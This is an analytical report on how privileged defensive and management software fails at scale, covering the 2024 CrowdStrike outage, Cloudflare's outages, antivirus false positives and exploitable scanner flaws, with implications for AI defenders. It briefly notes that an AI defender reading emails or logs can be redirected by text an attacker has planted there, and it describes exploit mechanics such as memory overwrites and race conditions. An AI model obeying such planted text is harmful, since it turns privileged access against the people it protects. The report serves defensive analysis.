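# How privileged defensive and management software causes systemic failures, and what this implies for AI defenders

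## What defensive and management software does and why it holds deep privileges

Defensive software detects, blocks or repairs attacks on computers. Examples include antivirus programs, firewalls, network monitors and the endpoint products that large organisations install on every laptop and server. Management software lets administrators monitor, configure, update or wipe many machines or accounts from one place. Most large organisations run both kinds, and both need more control over a machine than the person using it has.

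That power also makes their failures unusually large. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed around 8.5 million Windows systems, according to Harrison's article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. In 2020 investigators found malicious code in the signed updates of SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product. An AI defender is an AI system that detects, investigates or repairs security problems. It needs much of the same access to do the same work, so the older software's record is relevant to how much authority an AI defender should have.

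### User mode, kernel mode and SYSTEM

The processor in a Windows computer runs code in one of two modes. Applications such as browsers and spreadsheets run in user mode, where Windows gives each process (a running program) its own private range of memory addresses. One application cannot alter another's data, and if it crashes, the rest of the machine keeps running. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode. Many drivers also run in this mode. Drivers are modules that extend the kernel, originally to operate hardware such as disks and printers. All kernel-mode code shares a single address space, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can corrupt the operating system's data. Microsoft warns in its guidance for driver developers that a driver crash brings down the whole operating system.

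Windows runs core services under an account called SYSTEM, or formally LocalSystem, which no person signs in to. According to Microsoft's reference page *LocalSystem Account*, a service running under it has access to most objects on the computer, has the rights to debug other programs and load drivers, and uses the computer's own credentials when it contacts another server. Microsoft advises developers that most services do not need this much privilege. A program running as SYSTEM normally still runs in user mode, so its crash does not necessarily stop the machine, but the program can read or change almost anything there.

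### A suspicious file, from arrival to verdict

Suppose a clerk in an accounts office downloads a program disguised as an invoice. The clerk's PC has a sensor, the part of a security product that runs on each protected machine. A typical sensor combines kernel drivers, which watch and intercept activity, with a user-mode service, which analyzes it and often runs as SYSTEM. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the British security company Sophos have each described their sensors, which differ in detail but follow similar main steps.

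The sensor starts work when the PC boots, long before the download. Windows starts registered anti-malware drivers before other third-party components and, according to Microsoft, lets them control which boot drivers load afterwards. Vendors want to start early because malware that loads first can hide from whatever loads second. *Tech Analysis*, CrowdStrike's defence of its design, adds that a sensor that starts late may depend on Windows components that malware has already altered. In *Driving lessons*, Reed describes how the main Sophos driver starts before Windows has set up user mode or mounted the system drive, so it takes its entire configuration from the registry, the Windows settings database. A companion driver holds a list of known malicious drivers and keeps them from loading at the next boot. Protection already conflicts with availability at this stage. Windows has a class of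 driver labelled "Bad, but required for boot", which The Windows Club, a help site, explains as malware without which the computer cannot start.

When the browser saves the clerk's file, the kernel notifies the sensor's file-system filter driver, as it does whenever a program creates or changes a file. Security products often use such drivers to scan every new file that reaches the disk, as Microsoft explains in *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). The kernel also notifies drivers of each new process, so the sensor can monitor everything that runs, under any account. According to Watkiss in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, the Sophos driver responds to some events only by adding a record to a queue. For others, it suspends the activity, passes the event to the user-mode service and waits for a decision.

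That pause is much of the technical case for running in the kernel. Windows also offers an event stream that programs can read from user mode, but Watkiss points out that it always reports asynchronously and omits some details that Sophos needs. A report that ransomware has encrypted a folder does little to help the clerk, though an investigator can use it. CrowdStrike adds a performance argument, which is that some ransomware can write to the disk through a low-level memory mechanism whose traffic is almost impossible to pass to a user-mode program for inspection.

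To work out what the file is, the service parses it, reconstructing its internal structure from the raw bytes. This is hard for malware because attackers compress and scramble their programs until the bytes no longer match anything familiar. As Bulazel describes in *Inside the Emulator of Windows Defender*, antivirus software usually handles this by running the program inside an emulator, an imitation computer with its own processor, operating system and files, and recording which system functions the program calls. Microsoft Defender Antivirus, the product built into Windows, runs as SYSTEM so it can inspect the whole machine, and Microsoft acknowledges that this makes it a target.

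The sensor next compares the file with its detection data: signatures of known malware, rules about suspicious behaviour, and machine-learning models small enough to run on the PC. Vendors refresh this data through content updates, often several times a day, without replacing the sensor's program code. If the local data is not enough to classify the file, Defender can send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, to Microsoft's cloud service. If that check is also inconclusive, Defender locks the file and uploads a copy for closer analysis. Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight* describes this procedure for administrators. Meanwhile, the clerk sees a notice about what Microsoft calls a cloud security scan. Defender applies the resulting verdict whenever it encounters the same file again, and Microsoft claims that in many cases this process cuts the response time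 to new malware from hours to seconds.

If the verdict is "malicious", the sensor stops the program from starting, or kills it if it is already running, and then deletes the file or quarantines it where it cannot be run. Windows offers programs no way to opt out. In *How can I make sure the anti-malware software doesn't terminate my custom service?*, Raymond Chen (2026) told a customer who wanted an exemption for a program on its servers that none can exist, because malware would use it. Even a sensor that could not terminate a process could keep its threads from running. The customer can only ask each antivirus vendor for an exclusion, and malware might then pose as the excluded program. Windows therefore does little to stop a sensor from acting on a false positive, a verdict that something harmless is malicious. Vendors add some safeguards. For example, the Sophos driver that blocks malicious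 drivers at boot exempts any that carry a Microsoft or Sophos signature.

An intruder who gains administrator rights will often try to switch the sensor off, so vendors also want resistance to tampering. Since version 8.1, Windows has let them launch the analysis service as a protected process. Only code signed by Windows or the vendor can load into it, and, according to Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services*, not even administrators can stop it. Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, showed that a default Windows 10 machine denied access when a user running as SYSTEM with debugging rights tried to end Defender's service. However, Watkiss notes that a kernel driver can terminate any process, protected or not, and that malware campaigns commonly exploit this. This gives vendors another reason to keep a driver of their own in the kernel. Only the protected service can remove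 its own protection, so an administrator trying to stop a misbehaving sensor faces much the same obstacle as an intruder unless the vendor's own controls still work.

Last, the sensor reports to a console, usually a cloud service through which the organisation's security staff see all their machines. The console also sends instructions to the sensor. Customers use it to set policies and exclusions, and Sophos uses its console to deliver feature flags, which turn functions on or off remotely. Watkiss writes that Sophos can quickly disable a feature for one customer, one software version or all users. This is a sensible emergency measure, but it also shows that a single command from a vendor can affect every customer.

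Vendors have an obvious interest in defending their kernel access. Microsoft, which sells a competing product with the same architecture, accepts most of their reasons but concludes only that security software needed some kernel code on the Windows of 2024, though less than a vendor might choose to put there. In its view, a minimal kernel sensor can collect data and enforce decisions while parsing and update handling run in user mode, where Windows can recover from a failure. Microsoft has since been working with vendors to move sensors out of the kernel.

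### How management software gets its power

Management software often needs no kernel driver because its privileged access comes from the credentials it stores for other systems. A network-monitoring server polls routers, servers and databases every few minutes to check that they are working. Many of these systems require a login, so the server stores passwords or access keys. These frequently carry administrator rights because the same product also changes settings. Anyone who takes over the monitoring server may get all of these credentials.

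A device-management console sends commands to a client program on each laptop. The client commonly runs as SYSTEM because installing software, changing security settings and erasing a disk all require rights that ordinary employees lack. An administrator can use the console to wipe a stolen laptop in another country, but the same function can wipe ten thousand laptops that are still in use. The console also distributes updates, which machines install without waiting for their users to agree, because a delay may leave them unpatched when an attack comes. Management software can control defensive software too. For example, an administrator can set Defender's options for a whole fleet from Intune, Microsoft's management console.

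Cloud services add a form of access that doesn't go through the customer's own machines. An organisation that keeps its email and files in Microsoft 365 has a tenant there, its own separate area of the shared service. A backup product connects to the tenant as an application with its own identity. An administrator approves its permissions once, for example to read every mailbox, and from then on it can sign in with its own secret or certificate at any hour, with no employee present. Backup could hardly work otherwise, since it has to copy mailboxes even when their owners are on leave. But a supplier with a thousand customers may then hold standing access to all of their tenants.

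### Four properties that make failure dangerous

Four properties make defensive and management software dangerous when it fails: high privilege, wide reach, constant exposure to hostile input, and fast automatic updates. Much ordinary software has one or two of these. A word processor often opens hostile documents, but it runs with only the user's rights. A graphics driver runs in the kernel, but it doesn't examine malware. An endpoint sensor has all four properties, and each helps it protect computers.

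Privilege is the easiest to justify. If the sensor on the clerk's PC had only the clerk's rights, any malware the clerk ran could switch it off.

Reach is the set of machines or organisations that a single fault or command can affect. Organisations want wide reach because one unprotected laptop gives an intruder a foothold, and because detection improves as more machines supply data. Microsoft, for example, feeds its cloud models with signals from a vast network of sensors. This allows a file first seen in one office to be blocked in another, but it can also spread a mistaken verdict.

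Antivirus scanners have to open files that may be malicious. Stevens (2018), in *Windows Defender's Sandbox*, reasons that the Defender engine contains a lot of code for reading untrusted files in many formats, which means many potential bugs, and that an exploitable bug in a highly privileged process is a high risk. If the scanner opens an attachment on arrival, an attacker may not have to trick a user into opening it. Management software handles less hostile input by design, although a console with a login page on the internet can still receive input from anyone.

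Updates are frequent because malware changes fast, which is the reason Reed gives for Sophos's practice in *Content updates and product architecture*. This speed leaves less time for testing. CrowdStrike stresses that its rapid-response files are not executable code and hold only configuration data and inputs to existing rules, while Reed describes Sophos's content updates as either code or configuration changes that alter which code runs. Reed's description is the more useful guide to the danger, because data that affects how privileged code runs can trigger an unnoticed fault in that code, even if the data contains no instructions.

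### Failing open and failing closed

When a security product fails open, the system keeps running without its protection. Microsoft Defender's cloud check is designed to do this. By default, Defender holds a suspicious file for up to 10 seconds while it queries the cloud, and administrators can add up to 50 more. If the time runs out, Defender lets the file run, according to Microsoft. A user opening a genuine file loses a few seconds, but malware can start if the network is too slow for the cloud's answer to arrive in time.

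Failing closed means that the system itself stops. A crash in a sensor's kernel driver causes this because kernel code, in Microsoft's words, "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Windows halts the machine because continuing with corrupted kernel memory could destroy data. Reed adds that if the driver starts at boot, the outage can persist, because staff may have to start each machine in a recovery mode before it will boot normally.

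Neither failing open nor failing closed is right everywhere. Hospital staff may prefer an unprotected PC to one that doesn't work, while the operator of a payment system may prefer the reverse. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to make the sensor fail. Vendors can sometimes choose the behaviour in advance, but not once a driver has crashed. CrowdStrike's sensor, for example, disables certain functions on kernel versions that the company has not fully tested.

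### Four routes to failure

A vendor's mistake can cause a failure without any attacker. The vendor ships a faulty driver, a malformed content update or a detection rule that matches something harmless, and its customers' machines install it automatically. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began this way.

An attacker can also exploit a flaw in the defensive software on the protected machine. A crafted file may trigger a bug in the scanner that parses it, or an intruder with an ordinary account may use a bug in the sensor to become SYSTEM (privilege escalation). InfoGuard Labs, a security research group, has published a series on such weaknesses in endpoint products.

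An attacker who alters a product before the vendor signs it, as happened with Orion, reaches customers who have made no mistake. Their signature checks pass because the vendor's signature is genuine. This is one form of supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier's software, updates or credentials.

An attacker may not need a software flaw to misuse legitimate control. Someone with a stolen administrator password can sign in to the management console and issue commands that the product carries out as designed. Defensive products are also open to this misuse. *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, 2025) examines the repurposing of endpoint detection and response software (sensors with remote investigation and repair functions) as an offensive tool.

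## How a faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage and others like it

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a content update to the Windows sensors of its Falcon product. Machines that received it began to crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. No attacker was involved. The fullest evidence on the cause comes from CrowdStrike's own *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published on 24 July, and *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August. CrowdStrike faced lawsuits, which gave it reason to word its account carefully, but the August document includes the memory record of a crashed machine, and Microsoft had already published its own analysis of such a crash.

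Falcon sensors receive both sensor releases and content updates. Sensor releases contain program code and machine-learning models. CrowdStrike runs each release on its own computers first, then gives it to early adopters and later to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. In July 2024, content updates, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, went to all sensors without these stages, and customers could not hold them back. An organisation that deliberately ran an older sensor therefore still received the faulty data if its version was 7.11 or later.

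### How a missing input escaped five months of checks

CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor on 28 February 2024. It included a new way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which running programs exchange data. A "template type", compiled into the sensor, defined a fixed set of fields describing each named-pipe event. Detection engineers could later create a "template instance" by supplying a pattern for each field, either a specific one or a wildcard, which matches anything. CrowdStrike delivered these instances to sensors in a numbered data file, Channel File 291.

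The definition of the new form listed 21 fields, but the sensor code that collected the data supplied only 20. A check that compared the two numbers when CrowdStrike compiled the sensor would have caught the error in February, before any customer had the code. CrowdStrike wrote that check on the day of the outage and put it into production eight days later.

CrowdStrike's testing missed the mismatch because of the wildcards. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases with hand-picked data, and every case had a wildcard in the 21st field. Since a wildcard accepts any value, the sensor never had to fetch the value that did not exist. One test with a specific pattern in that field would have crashed a lab machine. A stress test on 5 March could not have found the fault either, because its test instance matched any value in the fields.

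CrowdStrike released the first real instance to customers the same day and three more between 8 and 24 April, and all of them worked. CrowdStrike said it released the July instances because of the March testing, its trust in the automatic validator and these earlier successes. But the earlier instances also had wildcards in the 21st field, so their success was not evidence that the field worked. Microsoft's certification programme for Windows drivers offered little extra protection. Its tests use the channel files that are current when CrowdStrike submits a sensor release, so they could not cover data that engineers wrote months later.

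On 19 July CrowdStrike deployed two more instances, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator passed both before release because it compared them with the form's definition, which listed 21 fields. It would have rejected the faulty one if it had compared them with the 20 inputs that the sensor actually supplied. The July review attributed the release to a bug in this validator. The August analysis makes that explanation look too narrow, because the validator was only the last of several checks that missed the same error.

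CrowdStrike also did not require staff to load each new template instance into a working sensor before release. Staff ran this check when they introduced a template type, but relied on the validator for later instances. Loading the faulty instance on a single Windows PC with the affected sensor would have revealed the problem, because the PC would have crashed at the next named-pipe event.

### What happened in the kernel

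CrowdStrike's kernel driver prepared the data for each named-pipe event as a list of 20 eight-byte memory addresses, each pointing to one input. The new pattern made the driver look up a 21st address, so it read the eight bytes just past the end of the list and treated them as an address. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, those bytes were the start of the record describing the first input. They did not point to valid memory, so Windows stopped the machine.

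The driver checked whether the address was empty, but not whether the list had a 21st entry. Checking for the entry, known as a bounds check, takes one comparison. With it, the detection rule would have failed to run, but the system would not have crashed. CrowdStrike added the check on 25 July.

CrowdStrike had designed the sensor's content interpreter to handle faulty content gracefully, but it could not handle this fault. Programs normally catch their own errors with try-except, but an invalid memory reference of this kind in the kernel "cannot be protected by try-except", according to the Windows debugger's description of the error. The driver therefore had to avoid making the bad read at all. In a user-mode service, the same mistake would probably have killed only the service. CrowdStrike notes that the flaw did not allow arbitrary writes to memory, which an attacker would want in order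 to take over the machine.

Any one of these checks would have prevented the outage, but the bounds check would have been the most valuable. The compile-time comparison catches one kind of mistake, and better test data catches the mistakes that testers think of. A bounds check works on every machine each time the driver reads the list, whatever error caused the request for a missing entry, and it doesn't depend on the vendor's release process working. With a staged rollout, the first machines would still have crashed, but CrowdStrike could have stopped the update before it reached the rest.

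### Why withdrawing the update did not revive the machines

The update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. It did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows machines that were switched off or disconnected throughout that period.

The faulty update went out in the early afternoon in Sydney and shortly after midnight in New York, which partly determined who was affected. The first reports came from Australia, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* (2026), and the incident grew as more companies came online in the morning. CrowdStrike's timeline suggests that much of this growth came from people finding machines that had already crashed. A computer switched on in London at nine in the morning could no longer receive the bad file, but the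 servers it depended on might have been down for hours.

Withdrawing the faulty file stopped new deliveries but did not fix machines that had already stored it on disk. Because CrowdStrike's driver loads early in the boot process, a restarted machine read the same file and crashed at the next named-pipe event, often before it could connect to the network and download the corrected version. Some machines downloaded it after several restarts, and CrowdStrike advised customers to try this, preferably with a wired connection.

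Otherwise, someone had to start Windows in safe mode or its recovery environment, where CrowdStrike's driver would not load, then delete the channel file and restart. This takes a few minutes on one computer, but it was difficult to do on thousands because the tools administrators use to repair machines remotely generally need a running operating system. Staff went from desk to desk or talked employees through the steps by phone. ITPro reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers manually.

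Disk encryption slowed the repair. BitLocker, the encryption system built into Windows, prevents a thief from starting a stolen laptop in another mode and tampering with its system files. Staff had to do almost the same thing to repair a machine, so if it was encrypted they often needed its 48-digit recovery key, which is different for every computer. Organisations usually keep these keys in a central directory, but some found that the servers holding the directory had crashed too. Few organisations had planned to use thousands of keys in one day.

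According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. CrowdStrike calculated the 97% by comparing all the sensors then connected with the number connected before the update, so the total included machines that had never crashed. ITPro incorrectly presents it as the share of affected devices that had recovered. If a third of the sensors had crashed, for example, 97% online overall would leave about 9% of the crashed machines still down. The 99% figure is compatible with a full recovery, because the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, but it doesn't establish one. A connected sensor also doesn't prove that the business applications on the same machine were working.

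### How large the damage was

The most widely quoted figure, 8.5 million devices, is an estimate that Microsoft published the day after the outage without giving a method. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* (2024) adds Microsoft's comparison that this was under 1% of Windows machines. Later articles dropped the uncertainty, and ITPro has "more than 8.5 million". The order of magnitude is probably right, since Microsoft has better data on Windows than anyone else, but nobody outside the company can check the number. The small percentage is also a poor measure of the disruption, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so its sensors were on check-in desks and hospital servers more often than on home PCs.

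The standard estimate of the financial loss is $5.4 billion, which covers only US Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Parametrix, an insurance company that specialises in cloud outages, produced the estimate within days of the event by modelling direct losses rather than adding up invoices or claims. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of those losses. Gizmodo (2025) correctly describes the figure as the cost to Fortune 500 companies, while ITPro applies it to affected companies in general. The estimate leaves out small businesses, public services and most companies outside the United States, so it is not a worldwide total.

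Airlines can count cancelled flights directly, but published totals still differ. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) gives an estimated 7,000 Delta cancellations over five days, affecting more than a million customers. ITPro gives 5,000. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500. Delta puts its cost at more than $500 million, which Gizmodo breaks down into $550 million of lost revenue and extra expense, less $50 million saved on fuel. Delta is seeking damages, so it has an interest in a high figure. Delta cancelled far more flights than United, so the faulty file alone cannot explain its five days of disruption. How a customer had built its systems, and how fast it could repair them, also made a large difference.

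Researchers have published systematic measurements of the outage's effects only for hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) used repeated scans of internet addresses belonging to US health care organisations. When a service stopped responding, the researchers used clues such as its web page and source code to work out what it did. They found interruptions at addresses corresponding to 759 hospitals, and 1,098 separate services that had gone down. They judged 239 of these services (21.8%) to be patient-facing, including staff portals for health records, medical image viewers and fetal monitoring systems. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The largest group, 631 services, had no clinical relevance or could not be classified, and included test systems and donation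 pages.

The median downtime was 5.1 hours, but this is a rough figure because the scanner checked each address only every 2.5 hours. The sample is also uneven, because most of the data came from health systems that use Epic, an electronic health record software, and because services in the cloud or behind firewalls are harder to see from outside.

A more serious limitation is that an outside scan can detect that a service has stopped but not why. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a separate outage in its central US region that overlapped with CrowdStrike's, and that outage or something else may have caused some of the 1,098 interruptions. The researchers claim only an association. They also had no confirmation from clinicians that a system was unusable when its address stopped responding. The study is good evidence that the disruption reached clinical technology across the country, but without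 data on what happened to patients, it can't show whether anyone was physically harmed.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. Its claims include gross negligence, breach of contract, computer trespass and fraud by omission. Software contracts usually limit what a vendor must pay when its product fails, but a court may set that limit aside if the vendor was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike's lawyers had argued in August 2024 that its contract with Delta capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, a small fraction of Delta's claimed loss.

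On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's suit and let much of it continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta may try to prove gross negligence. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on one computer first. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports that engineering claim. Whether the omission amounted to gross negligence is a legal question, and CrowdStrike can point to the tests and validation it did carry out. It can also cite United's faster recovery to dispute how much of Delta's loss it caused.

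CrowdStrike and Delta had sued each other by March 2026, when *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's annual report, described the exchange of evidence in Delta's case as ongoing. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in June 2026 that the courts had still not decided who was to blame. By then the US Department of Transportation had closed its investigation into Delta's treatment of stranded passengers, concluding that they had received prompt refunds and adequate help.

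Other plaintiffs have had less success. A federal judge in the Western District of Texas dismissed a shareholder suit in January 2026, finding that CrowdStrike's statements about its testing were neither false nor misleading in context. The same court had dismissed a consolidated class action by airline passengers in June 2025, and the plaintiffs appealed. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that a passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to hear a proposed class action. That dispute is about the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that restricts state-law claims over airline services, so the case could end without any court examining how CrowdStrike tests its updates.

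CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the incident, net of insurance, over the two financial years to January 2026. That is about a third of the loss that Delta alone claims. Unless Delta wins, customers and the public will have borne most of the cost of the outage.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up delivery and filters out attacks. When the network fails, many sites can go offline at once even when their own servers are working. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had what its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called its worst outage since 2019. According to the account he published that day, the fault began in a data file for a security feature.

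The feature was a machine-learning model that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot, or automated program. The model uses a list of request characteristics to compute the score. Cloudflare generated a new list every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bot operators change their methods quickly. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produced the list. The database query did not specify which copy of a table to read, so after the change it returned duplicate entries, and the list at least doubled in size.

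Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles web requests, had a limit of 200 features, which engineers had set so that it could reserve memory in advance. The new version of the proxy detected that the file exceeded this limit, but it had no code for continuing without a valid file. It crashed, and visitors received error pages.

The older version of the proxy, which Cloudflare was still using for some customers, stayed up but failed to calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of 0. A low score indicates a bot, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away real people. Customers without such rules may have noticed nothing. The same file had made the other version stop working. A proxy that keeps running with false scores does less immediate damage, but the failure is harder to spot because it produces no errors.

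Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a large attack because the network recovered and then failed again, which did not look like an internal fault. The network recovered at times because they were updating the database cluster gradually, so some of the five-minute runs still produced a good file. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and restored an earlier one. Traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30, though some services took until 17:06. Recovery was much easier than for CrowdStrike's customers because Cloudflare controlled all the failed machines and could still reach them.

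A second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. As part of that work, they switched off an internal testing tool through a configuration system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds. The change exposed a coding error that had gone unnoticed for years, and this time only the older proxy failed.

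### Wrong verdicts

An update can also cause an outage when the security software runs as designed. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released detection data that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a program Windows uses to run many of its core services, as a virus. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software quarantined the file, and the machines lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

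The repair resembled the one in 2024. McAfee withdrew the data within hours, but computers with no network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to restore the missing file by hand. McAfee later acknowledged that its test systems had not included the affected combination of Windows and antivirus versions. A bounds check would not have helped, because the data was valid and the scanner read it correctly. A rule that the software must never remove a file essential to Windows without further confirmation might have helped. However, malware sometimes replaces or infects system files, and the rule could delay its removal.

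Microsoft made a related mistake in May 2026, when Defender flagged root certificates belonging to DigiCert, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software publishers. Windows accepts the certificate of a website or signed program only if the chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate on its trusted list. If antivirus software removes a trusted root, the computer may reject genuine websites and programs that the scanner never examined. The harm from a false positive therefore depends on how many other things rely on the flagged item, which the scanner's average accuracy does not reflect.

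Defender had a different kind of fault on 18 August 2026, when its scans crashed. When scans fail, a computer may keep running with less protection than its owner thinks it has. A hurried security fix was suspected of causing the crashes. This is plausible, because urgent fixes leave less time for testing and emergency security work did cause Cloudflare's December outage, but the link is unconfirmed.

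### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases, the company had stricter controls for program code than for the data the code read. CrowdStrike tested and staged its sensor releases but sent out content updates once a validator had passed them. The file it released on 19 July contained no program code, but it determined which part of memory the driver tried to read. Cloudflare's feature list and McAfee's virus definitions were not programs either. Treating data differently from code made it easier to release data quickly, but gave engineers little reason to ask what a bad file could make privileged software do.

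The updates then spread too quickly for the companies to learn from the first failures. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, which is fast by most standards, but millions of machines already had it. Cloudflare could send a new feature list or configuration change to its whole network before its engineers had seen the effect on any machine. The companies had a real reason to send updates quickly, since attackers also move quickly. But CrowdStrike's July 2024 update was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques, and the company has not described any emergency that required every customer to have it within the hour.

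The software also lacked a safe way to respond when an update was wrong. CrowdStrike's driver could have skipped the faulty rule, and Cloudflare's proxy could have kept using the last feature list that worked. Both safeguards are simple to build once developers accept that the company's own files may be defective. McAfee's problem was harder because its software could not tell a mistaken definition from a correct one. It could only have limited the actions it took based on any single definition. After the November outage, Cloudflare said it would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input.

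## Exploitable flaws in antivirus engines and other security products

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare accidentally produced the files that crashed their own software. An attacker can build a malformed file and choose every byte of it. If the file triggers an exploitable flaw in a privileged scanner, the attacker may gain control of the machine.

### Why a scanner is a good target

To find malware in an archive attached to an email, an antivirus engine has to decode the email, open the archive and unpack the program inside. At each step, it uses lengths, addresses and tables in the data to locate the next piece. Whoever made the file chose these values, so the engine must check each one before using it. If it misses one, it may write past the end of the memory it has reserved, and an attacker who controls what it writes there can sometimes make the engine run their own code.

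Any program that reads complicated files has this problem, but a scanner reads them without waiting for a user to open them. Researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software, noted that an attacker could reach Microsoft's antimalware engine just by getting content written somewhere on the disk. Their examples, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Fixes Antimalware Engine Flaw Found by Google Experts*, include browser caches and downloads the user has not yet confirmed. An AI defender that reads emails or logs faces a comparable risk, because an attacker may have planted text there to redirect it.

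The amount of code matters too. *Attacking EDRs Part 4* (p0w1_, 2025) puts Microsoft's engine at almost 20 megabytes, all in a single file.

### Parsing flaws that let a file run code

In June 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero published a set of critical flaws in Symantec's antivirus products, including the Norton range. One was in the code that unpacked compressed programs, which Symantec ran inside the kernel on Windows. An emailed file could therefore corrupt kernel memory before the recipient opened anything. Symantec did not need to unpack files in the kernel, and the same bug in a process with few privileges would have given an attacker much less access.

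In May 2017 Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a similar flaw (CVE-2017-0290) in the engine that Windows Defender shared with several other Microsoft products. It involved NScript, a component that evaluated anything resembling JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. NScript interpreted untrusted code as SYSTEM and without a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what an attacker can do after taking it over.

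*Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017), from the European Union's computer emergency team (CERT-EU), describes several ways to get a malicious file to the antivirus engine. An attacker could send the file by email or instant message, put it on a website, or upload it to a server that hosts users' files. The victim did not have to read the email. If real-time scanning was off, the attacker had to wait for the next scheduled scan. A successful attack gave the attacker full control of the machine as SYSTEM.

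Ormandy considered the flaw "wormable", meaning malware could use it to spread from machine to machine without human help. Microsoft released a fix in less than three days and expected it to reach most machines automatically within another 48 hours. Neither CERT-EU nor SecurityWeek reported any attack that used the flaw. The same kind of automatic updating that spread CrowdStrike's faulty file helped here, because few organisations could have tested and installed a patch by hand in that time.

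Attackers exploited CVE-2021-1647, another flaw in Microsoft's engine, before Microsoft fixed it on 12 January 2021. Stone's analysis for Project Zero, *CVE-2021-1647*, is based on a sample of the exploit. The error was in the code for unpacking programs protected with ASProtect. Such a program contains a table of its sections, which the engine used to decide how much memory to reserve. The engine mishandled tables that listed the same address twice, so it could reserve too little memory and then copy thousands of bytes past the end. The attackers built on this overwrite until they could read and change any of the engine's memory.

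Microsoft fixed the Defender flaw mainly by adding one check that rejects a table with repeated or descending addresses. CrowdStrike's driver lacked a similarly small check in 2024. Stone thought someone could have found the Defender flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. She saw no sign that anyone had fuzzed this code extensively.

### Later fuzzing and the unused sandbox

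p0w1_ has since fuzzed the engine at length and published the results in May 2025. The tests began with a large malware collection, in which more than 10,000 files each made the engine run some code that the others did not. To keep the conditions realistic, p0w1_ captured the memory of a working copy of Defender just before it read a file, then restarted from that point again and again with altered contents.

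The tests found nine bugs. Some crashed Defender on an ordinary machine, while others appeared only with extra memory checks switched on. p0w1_ judged that none of them allowed code execution. A second, more advanced fuzzer ran for a month and found no further crashes.

This is fairly good evidence that exploitable parsing flaws in Defender are now hard to find. It is weaker evidence that few remain, since fuzzing tests only the code its inputs reach. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed another remote code execution flaw in the engine, CVE-2026-45584, in May 2026.

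A crash can also help an attacker. p0w1_ describes sending malware that Defender would normally catch along with a file that crashes Defender. Microsoft rated the reported bugs as moderate and decided they didn't need immediate fixes, but it fixed them all without an announcement soon after p0w1_ published.

Since 2018, Microsoft has offered a stronger protection that lets Defender parse files in a separate sandboxed process while the main service keeps its privileges. An attacker who takes over the parser then needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Microsoft does not seem to have made this the default. In 2021 Stone saw only the main process, running as SYSTEM, on Windows 10 machines with default settings. p0w1_ later traced scans to an engine loaded in that same process, and malformed files crashed it, which suggests the sandbox was off there too. These two researchers' observations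 suggest that most users went without the sandbox for years, but they don't establish how many organisations have switched it on or what Microsoft's default was by late 2026.

### File-handling flaws and the Defender exploits of 2026

Sandboxing the parser gives little protection against flaws that let an attacker misuse the scanner's power over files. Defender needs SYSTEM rights to quarantine a malicious file wherever it is, and to restore it if the verdict was wrong. An ordinary user lacks those rights but may control the folder that contains the file. If that user can change where the file's path leads after Defender checks it and before Defender acts on it, Defender may overwrite or expose a protected system file. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, a form of race condition. It involves no memory error, so a bounds check would not prevent it.

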